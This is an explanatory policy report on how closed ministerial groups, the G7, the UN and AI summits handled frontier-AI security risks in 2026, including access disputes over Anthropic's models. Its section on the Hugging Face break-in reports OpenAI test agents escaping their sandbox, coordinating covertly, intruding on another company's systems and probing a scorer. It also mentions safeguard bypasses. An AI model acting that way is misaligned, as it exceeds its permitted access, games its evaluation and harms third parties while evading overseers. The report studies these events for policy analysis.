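# Closed ministerial groups and broad international forums for handling national security risks from frontier AI

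## What are the two kinds of forum, and which AI threats do they handle?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments deal with the security risks of these models in two kinds of international forum: private meetings of a few allied ministers, and summits or United Nations bodies open to most or all states. A government that learns a model can do serious harm must decide whom to tell, in which forum, and what written record to leave. The decision is hard because the same information often helps both defenders and attackers. If a model has found a flaw in widely used software, the people who must repair it need the details, and so does anyone who wants to exploit it.

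A closed ministerial group is a small set of governments whose ministers meet privately, by invitation, and publish at most an agreed summary. The Five Country Ministerial closely fits this description. It is the annual meeting of security and interior ministers from the five states in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Diplomats call such governments like-minded states, meaning that they regard one another as sharing values and security interests.

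The participants agree on a communiqué that omits whatever they want to keep private. Outsiders can seldom tell how much they omit, but the August 2026 meeting in Sydney gives some idea. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the growing capacity to do harm with AI had dominated the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime* (2026). Yet AI comes last of the five priorities in the UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026). In the full text, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), the ministers wrote that they had discussed the "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny", but they did not name any.

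A broad forum is a summit or United Nations body that is open to most or all states, including rivals, and holds at least part of its proceedings in public. An open coalition, in which a group of states signs a public text that other states may join later, lies somewhere between the two kinds. A recent example is the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it on 9 November 2026, together with ten companies and four civil society organisations, and left it open to new endorsements.

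Under the consensus rule, a meeting adopts a text only if no participant objects, so any member can have a sentence removed. The G7 (a group of seven large advanced economies, with the European Union) and many UN negotiations work this way. Some bodies can vote instead. The UN Security Council passes a resolution with nine of its fifteen votes unless one of the five permanent members vetoes it, and the UN General Assembly can also vote. A chair can also publish a statement under the chair's own name, as France did after the G7 digital ministers discussed frontier AI on 20 October 2026 (meeting described for a Japanese news site in 春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Countries that object can stay out of an open coalition, but its text may then lack major signatories. The United States, China and Britain are all missing from the first list of signatories to the Paris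 text.

### Four properties that the labels run together

People often use "small" or "closed" to describe several features of a forum at once: how many members it has, whether rivals are present, whether the talks are private, and what rank the participants hold. Each feature can be chosen separately and has different effects. The number of members determines how many governments must agree. The presence of rivals limits what a government can safely disclose, and privacy limits what outsiders learn. A minister can usually commit a government to more than an official can. In the table, "rivals" means rivals of the United States and its allies, chiefly China and Russia.

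| Body | Members | Rivals present? | Private talks? | Usual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Country Ministerial | 5 states | No | Yes, with a communiqué afterwards | Interior and security ministers |
| G7 | 7 states and the EU | No | Yes, with a communiqué or chair's statement | Heads of government; ministers in separate meetings |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Yes | Public by default, private if the Council so decides | Ambassadors; sometimes ministers or leaders |
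| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Yes | Debates public, much of the drafting private | Ambassadors; leaders every September |
| AI summits | Varies with the host; 28 states and the EU signed the first declaration, in 2023 | China signed in 2023 | Mixed | Leaders, ministers and company executives |

The Security Council fits neither label well. It has fifteen members, according to the Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, so it is much closer in size to the G7 than to the General Assembly. But its permanent members include China and Russia as well as the United States. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three AI companies briefed the Council when it took up AI on 23 September 2026. States sent representatives of very different ranks, including the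 British and French foreign ministers, a White House science adviser and China's ambassador, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

That meeting was public, which is the default under the Council's provisional rules of procedure, but the Council can decide to meet in private and have the only copy of the record kept by the Secretary-General. It can therefore hide a discussion from the press and most of the world's governments, but not from China or Russia, which are permanent members. Small, private forums can include rivals, and so can bilateral meetings. The day after the Council met, President Trump received President Xi at the White House with AI on the agenda.

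The other properties don't always occur together either. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, who rank below ministers, issued an entirely public warning about frontier AI. Membership can also change during a meeting. At the G7 session of 20 October, as 春夏冬 reported, only the G7 members and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, took part in the discussion of AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined for the other item, the protection of young people online. The hosts seem to have limited the AI security discussion to a smaller group because it involved more secret information.

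### The break-in at Hugging Face

A July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, shows who knows what when a frontier model does harm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing two of its own models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures skill at exploiting software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Both ran with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure the most they could do. They ran as agents, programs that carry out long series of steps without a person directing each one, and OpenAI had tried to seal them off from the internet.

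In its technical report, OpenAI dated the start of the agents' escape to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator control over one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, described the attack as an effort to obtain the test's solutions, but after reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues judged that it served mainly to find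 out how the automatic scorer worked.

It took several days to link the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and had contacted law enforcement, but they did not know which model was behind the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. On 20 July the two companies shared their findings, saw that the same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations, and realized the incidents were connected. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

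OpenAI had seen warning signs earlier. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software repository. They took the repository offline and applied fixes, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A rule requiring companies to report what they know would not have helped much in June, because the people in charge did not yet understand the activity they had detected.

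What governments knew is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relayed a claim by Reuters' unnamed sources that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI. The claim is compatible with the two companies' dates if "activity" means the attack on Hugging Face. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had informed federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. The same day, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

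Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained in September that the US Congress had passed no law on how to report AI incidents, what counts as one, or who should investigate. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Reporting rules matter for every forum in the table because ministers can pass on only the information they receive.

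### Who holds the information, and who must act

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, a model finds the weak points, writes the attack code or carries out the intrusion. The Five Eyes agency heads expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. *Five Eyes security alliance issues warning on AI risks* (Gliddon, 2026) quotes their June statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months". Knowledge of such an attack is scattered, as it was in July. The victim has the logs, the developer has the record of what its model did, and intelligence agencies may know of similar attempts elsewhere. A huge number of people must also act. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) sets out the agencies' advice to ordinary organisations, which was to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for a breach.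 This advice has to reach those organisations, not just ministers. The details of an unrepaired flaw, however, need to be shared privately, as OpenAI did with JFrog, the maker of the software through which OpenAI's agents had escaped.

Defenders may need access to frontier models as well as information. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines. A month later the Five Country ministers committed to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models" for cyber security, which suggests that governments now regard access as something to arrange among allies.

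A model can help with biological or chemical weapons by supplying knowledge or troubleshooting that a would-be attacker lacks. The G7 chair's statement of October named chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and the signatories in Paris also singled out this class of misuse. Judging the danger requires both developers' test results and the knowledge of government weapons specialists, who can tell which of a model's answers would work in practice. Much of that specialist knowledge is secret for good reason, and publishing a detailed judgement could itself help an attacker. Developers must then restrict what their models will answer, while suppliers of materials and health authorities must act in every country, because an outbreak would not stop at an alliance's borders. A prohibition is easier to discuss openly than the evidence behind it. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of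 the AI company Anthropic, did not need to reveal any test results when he asked the Security Council for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons.

Model theft means copying a model's weights, the numbers that a developer obtains by training and that define the model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or permission. The developer's security staff hold the evidence of an intrusion, and intelligence services may know who is behind it. Both have reasons to keep quiet, particularly if the suspected thief is a government taking part in the forum. Only the developer, the companies that run its data centres, and the states that can protect them must act. OpenAI's response to a different kind of harm in July illustrates the measures involved. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research models, and it later moved saved copies to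 restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys.

Information about theft is probably the best suited to a closed group. Even close allies sort what they share by sensitivity. Britain and Canada promised on 13 October to exchange information on frontier AI risks and capabilities, in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They specified Five Eyes channels, where appropriate, for "sensitive reporting", according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

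The fourth threat is a system acting outside human control, taking actions that its developer did not authorise and may not be able to stop in time. The July break-in was a limited case. The agents pursued a test score, and OpenAI could still shut them down once it understood what was happening. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model responsible for most of the activity. In such a case, one company holds almost all the evidence. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had unusually good access: they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and had the right to redact non-public information from their report. They wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they noted. They also acknowledged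 weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

The developer must act first by stopping the system. The owners of any computers it has reached must act next, and they may live anywhere. A rival government is in a different position than it is with theft, because its own laboratories could have the same accident and its own networks could be harmed. At the Security Council in September, Amodei called for international reporting mechanisms for serious safety incidents, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

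## What have small groups of allied governments done about AI threats?

Small groups of allied governments dealt with frontier AI repeatedly in 2026, issuing warnings, listing topics they had discussed and promising to share information. But the United States acted alone in the decision that most visibly affected allied defenders. In June it barred all foreigners, including citizens of its closest allies, from Anthropic's two most capable models. Allied governments then spent part of the summer asking for access to such models.

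### The Five Country Ministerial, 2024 to 2026

The ministers of the five states put AI first in their 2024 communiqué, gave it no section in 2025 and put it last in 2026. But an item's position is a poor guide to its importance. The day before the August 2026 meeting in Sydney, New Zealand's representative, Mark Mitchell, listed AI first among his topics in the New Zealand National Party's *Five Country Ministers meet on security challenges* (2026). The wording is more informative, so the table compares the AI section that the Five Country Ministerial (2024) agreed with the one that the Australian Department of Home Affairs published after the Sydney meeting.

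| Subject | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | New jobs, productivity, cyber defence | Prosperity, better public services, more capable citizens |
| Source of the risk | Rapid development and deployment, which could create new weaknesses in AI systems and through them, and help malign actors | Use of AI by malicious actors |
| Harms | Disinformation, malware, terrorist content, sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material | None in the AI section; terrorism, scams and hostile states elsewhere in the text |
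| Models | Nothing | Characteristics that may call for more government scrutiny |
| Industry | Nothing in the AI section | Closer work with companies, including timely access to frontier models |
| International rules | Joint work so that shared values shape standards and governance | Nothing |
| Exchange among the five | Information on national frameworks for managing AI risks | Lessons from national tabletop exercises |

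In 2024 the ministers worried mainly about what people make with AI. By 2026 they were discussing the models themselves, including which ones governments should examine more closely and how to get access to them. They had also moved from comparing regulatory frameworks to comparing tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. That sounds like more practical preparation, although the ministers did not say what the emergencies were. The exercises were national, so the text is not evidence that the five governments have rehearsed a response together.

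The 2026 text has no counterpart to the 2024 text's promise to shape international standards and governance, or to its warning that fast development could create dangers of its own. In the 2026 section the ministers tied the risks to malicious actors, but in the main incident of that summer, six weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The ministers also discussed the "public safety implications" of AI models, a phrase broad enough to cover an accident. They may well have talked about Hugging Face and chosen not to write it down.

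Changes of government may explain some of the difference. Australia's minister, Tony Burke, attended his first meeting two years before the Sydney one, and all four of his counterparts have changed since. One of the newcomers represents President Trump, who has argued publicly against regulating AI. A joint text needs American agreement, so a sentence on international governance would have been hard to keep. This is a guess, but it fits the 2025 text, which was also agreed with the Trump administration and has no such sentence.

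The Five Country Ministerial (2025), which met in London on 8–9 September, mentioned AI but gave it no section of its own. The ministers wanted to use AI to help manage migration. They named AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as a growing harm, and noted that both terrorists and the agencies pursuing them could exploit the technology. They wrote nothing about frontier models, AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons. They also didn't report whether they had kept aligning their work on AI, as they had promised a year earlier. The three texts therefore don't show whether the work of 2024 continued quietly or lapsed until events revived it.

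At a press conference on 26 August, Burke told reporters that attackers used to need two and a half years to get from finding a vulnerability to exploiting it, and now need about ten hours (Burke, 2026, *TRANSCRIPT*). He gave no source for either figure and did not say whether they described typical attacks or the fastest ones. He spoke of "extensive conversations" about using AI against terrorism, drug smuggling, scams and organised crime, but said he would always be limited in what he could say. The reporters then asked about a royal commission, migration and a possible criminal investigation, but not about AI.

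News reports made the meeting sound more alarmed than that. Daily Sabah and other outlets attributed the word "dominated" to Burke, but it is not in his transcript. He described a discussion at least as much about what governments could do with AI as about its threats. The word may be the reporter's summary, so it is weak evidence that the communiqué played the subject down.

The ministers set no deadlines for the AI work they described and put no office in charge of it. If they agreed on any characteristics that call for scrutiny, companies can't know whether their next model has them.

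### The cyber agencies' warning of June 2026

Two months before Sydney, the leaders of the cyber security agencies in the same five countries, the Five Eyes, had published a much more urgent text, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Muncaster attributed it correctly, but NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) credited the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a forum of the watchdogs that check on intelligence agencies. Six people signed the text, and it does not name the council.

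Four of the signatories run the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, each of which is part of its country's signals intelligence agency. The two American signatories are the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, and the head of the National Security Agency's cyber security directorate. Unlike a watchdog, these six organisations have special knowledge of attacks in progress, so their forecast that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence within months deserves more weight.

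However, the agencies asked readers to take their warning on trust. They wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster, but they described no attack and named no model or company. They expected AI to reveal new flaws, including "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which attackers can use before the software's maker knows about them. They admitted that the actions they recommended were not new, only more urgent. The agencies addressed most of the text to boards and chief executives, and wanted them to treat cyber security as a business risk instead of a technical matter to delegate.

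The agencies asked companies to patch faster and vendors to build security into their products from the start, but made no new promises themselves. What they wrote about government was mainly that their partnership was "deep and transparent" and that their sharing of threat information was critical to collective security. They did not offer to share more of it with the organisations they were addressing. Britain and Canada pointed to the warning in October as an example of joint action, but offered no evidence that it had changed organisations' habits.

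In the warning, published on 22 June, the agencies also urged organisations to use AI to find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents faster. That advice was difficult to follow that day because one of the five governments had just forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models.

### Who may use Anthropic's most capable models?

Anthropic had restricted its Mythos models from the start. In April it gave a preview to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defenders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the company withheld the model from everyone else because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz,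 2026).

At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations, and EU institutions openly demanded access, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. The Australian government and a few companies obtained an earlier Mythos model about a week before the American ban, according to *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way*, a commentary by the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers and a weaker source than the others.

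On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the invited group and put Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, on general sale. When users asked Fable 5 certain questions about cyber security and biology, Anthropic's software passed them to a less capable model. Anyone who got round those safeguards would have much of the cyber capability that Anthropic had tried to keep for selected defenders.

That possibility seems to have prompted the ban. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards.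 Security researchers at Amazon had claimed to have found one, according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic disputed the claim and argued that no developer could make its safeguards impossible to bypass. The company couldn't readily tell which users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everyone.

The government may not have acted purely on security grounds, since it had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since February over military use of the company's models. Some analysts thought the ban was meant to keep Mythos from the Chinese government. If so, it was far broader than that purpose required. The wording Anthropic published has no exception for allies, so a British official testing a model for weaknesses lost access along with everyone else.

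Washington probably did not consult its allies first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A department that skipped a review within its own government is unlikely to have held one with foreign governments. Washington could still have warned its allies privately without the public knowing.

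#### What the allies asked for at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, a few days after the ban. They discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models so they could strengthen their cyber defences. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that European access was in America's interest too, because the two sides use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected, so an attack on a European bank could hurt American ones.

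The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report, left open whether the partners would be countries or companies. This matters to the allies because if a country counts as a partner, its government can expect access and decide which of its agencies and firms need it most. If only companies count, the United States can approve or reject them one at a time, and an allied government can only hope that the companies that most need access are approved.

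As far as the report shows, the leaders did not announce such a scheme in their joint statement. They promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. The reported assignment is mostly economic and does not include biological weapons, model theft or loss of control. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined the leaders for lunch on the last day, which gave the companies whose models were in dispute a chance to make their case directly.

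#### What they got

On 26 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Wingrove and Metz did not indicate their nationality. The US government appears to have approved organisations one by one. The phrase matches the one from Evian, but that is not enough to conclude that the allies had won their scheme.

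Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. His letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the need for a licence to export either model. It also covered "deemed exports", the American legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

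The known terms of the settlement concern Anthropic and the US government. According to MeriTalk, the company agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more with the government. Allied complaints at Evian may have sped up the settlement, but there is no public sign that the allies negotiated any of the terms or that the United States promised to consult them next time.

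Washington also had less formal ways to control access. During the dispute, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI first offered a preview to government-approved partners and planned a wider release within weeks. An informal request needs no export order, so allies have no legal decision to contest.

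The NATO summit in Ankara on 7–8 July gave the allies another chance to press their case. By then anyone could buy access to Fable 5 again, and the dispute was about the more restricted models. Two days before the summit, Stanciuc expected the subject to come up in informal conversations but hardly at all on the official agenda. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that NATO had to adapt, because every capability available to its adversaries was also available to its members if they moved first. Her argument depends on the members being able to use the models. The Congressional Research Service recorded no NATO decision on access in its account of the dispute, updated on 14 October.

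According to the same account, both models are back in use, and Fable 5 is generally available. But the end of the export controls did not oblige Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to anyone. When the controls ended, the company announced that it was still coordinating with the government to bring in more "domestic and international partners". An allied agency that wants Mythos 5 therefore needs an invitation from Anthropic, and in practice American officials have a say in whom the company invites.

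The five ministers' August promise of "timely access to frontier models" looks like a response to the June ban. It is the closest these texts come to an allied commitment on access, but it is weak because the ministers did not specify who would get access or how quickly. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, represented the United States in Sydney, but the Commerce Department had imposed the ban, and nothing in the communiqué would prevent it from imposing another.

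The Congressional Research Service noted reports that the sudden loss of both models had renewed efforts by some foreign governments to rely less on American technology.

### The G7's digital ministers

The G7's digital and technology ministers, a separate group, met in Paris in May and online on 20 October. They were also in contact on 22 September, though it is unclear whether this was a meeting. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that day that he had spoken with his G7 counterparts about creating an international organisation for AI safety, a "technology stability board" that would help test models before release. The Canadian Press story, carried by Narcity as *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, doesn't name the counterparts or call the exchange a meeting.

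Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* describes the October session as the ministers' first gathering since Paris. This is consistent with Solomon's 22 September conversation with his counterparts if he joined an informal group call or spoke to them one by one. On the present evidence, that conversation should not be counted as a formal G7 meeting.

In October the ministers discussed how to share information after a cyberattack involving advanced AI, and how to report and respond quickly. Japanese companies had already seen a sharp rise in break-ins to their computer systems, which the agency linked partly to misuse of AI. A reporting arrangement would have to settle what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom, and how soon. Jiji Press did not report agreement on any of these points. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the developer each had only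 part of the information for several days, so a duty to report quickly would achieve little unless someone also had the job of matching reports from different companies and countries.

The ministers agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, which falls short of choosing a method or running a joint test. Two governments can test the same model with different tasks, safeguards and amounts of computing time, and reach different conclusions about whether it is dangerous, so neither can simply rely on the other's result. Common methods would let them divide the work and compare findings, and would make it harder for a company to favour the government with the easiest test.

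It is also unclear how firmly each government supports even these modest steps. All G7 members had agreed to the 2023 Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The October meeting, by contrast, ended with the French chair's own statement, which is weaker evidence of American agreement than a joint communiqué would be.

### Canada's meeting of 18 September

Four days before he spoke to the G7, Solomon convened another meeting of ministers on AI safety. He called it a meeting with G20 ministers. The G20 is a forum of major economies that includes China and Russia. But in an October joint statement republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, Britain and Canada called it a meeting of "like-minded ministers", a term diplomats would not normally use for a group that included those two countries.

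Neither account names any participant except Solomon. He may have invited ministers from some G20 countries and left out the rivals, which would make both descriptions roughly true. Or he may have invited the whole G20, in which case "like-minded" is misleading. The difference matters because ministers could hardly discuss intelligence about a Chinese attempt to steal a model with China present, but only a meeting that included China could have produced an understanding with Beijing about accidents.

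The stated purpose was to strengthen international cooperation on AI safety. Neither account mentions an agreed text or a promise. Solomon's talks with the G7 on 22 September may have continued the discussion, but he mentioned the two events separately and did not say that one led to the other.

Canada's agreement with Britain on 13 October is more specific. It renews a partnership on the science of AI safety that the two governments formed in May 2024. They plan to share information on risks and compare ways of testing models, and will look into exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations. They can use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, so they don't have to build a secure route of their own.

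Britain and Canada also intend to develop compatible security standards, so that each country can recognise practices that meet the other's standard, and to identify areas for common international standards later. The five ministers had dropped international standards from their AI section by 2026. Seven weeks after Sydney, Britain and Canada returned to the subject in an agreement that did not need American approval. This is consistent with the United States having been the obstacle in the larger group, but the two governments may simply have found it easier to write about standards in an agreement devoted to AI than in a communiqué that also had to cover drugs, terrorism and the Olympic Games.

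The British-Canadian statement is still mostly a plan. It has no budget or timetable, and "exploring" staff exchanges doesn't commit either side to send anyone. It does describe activities that could be checked later, such as a coordinated evaluation of a particular model, while the Sydney communiqué describes almost none.

### Reading the public record

The five ministers' communiqué says they discussed the characteristics of models that may need more scrutiny, but only the participants know how detailed these conversations were. The wording could refer to a secret paper with precise thresholds or to twenty minutes of general talk. The communiqué is good evidence only that all five governments were willing to be publicly associated with the subject. Ministers' later remarks don't help much, since a host has every reason to present the meeting as substantial and can cite secrecy when asked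 for details.

Governments' later actions are a better guide to whether the five ministers reached a real understanding. If they agreed on which models need scrutiny, their national testing bodies should start to apply similar criteria to new models at about the same time. If they agreed on access, agencies in Canberra or Ottawa should receive the next restricted model soon after their American counterparts do. Outsiders could observe both, at least in part. The ban of 12 June already provides some evidence of this kind, since whatever the allies had told one another in private beforehand did not stop one member's decision from cutting off the rest.

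The public record probably also understates how well private cooperation works. Disputes between allies over access become public within days because companies and officials complain to reporters. But if one agency warns another about a flaw and the other repairs it in time, both have good reason to keep quiet. A closed group that did this well would leave few traces, so outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a group that did very little.

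## What have summits and the United Nations done about the same threats?

Summits and UN bodies publish far more than ministerial groups do, so outsiders can more easily see what they have achieved. Over four AI summits between 2023 and 2026, governments moved from warning of catastrophe to planning investment. In 2024 they first agreed on a description of severe risks and planned to work out when a risk becomes severe, but have still not agreed on any thresholds. The UN set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue in 2025. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year.

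### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed | Security threats in the text | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Cyber security, biotechnology, loss of control | Safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU (ministers); 10 states and the EU (leaders) | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
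| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 states and organisations, without Britain and the United States | Too little, in Britain's view | Access, inclusion and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | One general paragraph | Access and growth |

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park, where all the governments represented signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined them a year later. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cyber security, biotechnology and models that don't do what people intend, but they did not mention the theft of models.

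The commitments were much weaker than the warning. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own safety policies, working together "as appropriate". They named no country as a threat and allowed for different national approaches, which probably made the text easier for China to sign.

In a smaller meeting on the summit's second day, leaders of ten states and the EU discussed safety testing with executives from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not one of the ten. Six months later at Seoul, the same ten states and the EU signed the leaders' declaration and announced their ambition to form an international network for the science of AI safety. So even at the summits, a like-minded group took on some of the practical work.

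The more important Seoul text for security is the ministerial statement, reproduced in full in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The ministers described two ways a model could pose severe risks. It could meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

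The ministers' description of evading oversight fits the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face well. They referred to a model's "propensity" to evade oversight as well as its capability, so a test based on their wording would have to examine what a model tends to do, which is harder to measure than what it can do.

But the ministers left out cyberattacks, even though most of their governments had signed the Bletchley warning about cyber security. They also limited the wording on weapons to non-state actors. They recalled the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which bind states, but did not describe as a severe risk a model that helps a government's secret weapons programme.

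At the Paris summit, France concentrated instead on access to AI and on sharing its benefits, as the policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) noted. A note above the final statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. According to DW, US Vice-President JD Vance warned other countries in his speech against cheap technology from authoritarian governments, and left before President Macron gave the closing address.

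Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. A British spokesperson complained that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, found it hard to tell what the British government disagreed with. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the complaint five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords, and added that Britain had signed a separate agreement on cyber security at the summit.

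This explanation is less convincing because Britain endorsed a declaration with hardly anything about national security a year later. In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), the participants wrote that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important, and recognised the value of secure AI systems and "industry-led voluntary measures". They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The rest of the declaration is about access to computing resources, skills, science, energy and economic growth.

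The endorsers listed in that copy include the United States, China and Russia. The total grew from 88 in Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The summit also drew pledges to invest more than $250 billion in AI infrastructure, which helps explain why a host might prefer this agenda.

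The group at Bletchley, which included China, agreed on much stronger security wording than the larger groups that followed. The wording may have weakened because more countries had to accept it, but each host also chose its own priorities, and the American government that signed in New Delhi in 2026 was far more hostile to AI regulation than the one that signed at Bletchley. Four summits are too few to separate these causes.

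### What happened to the promised thresholds?

At Seoul, the ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, the points at which a model would pose a severe risk without added safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

The ministers planned to develop proposals but did not promise to adopt them. Governments described this plan more boldly in public. The UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* carried a headline about setting "red lines".

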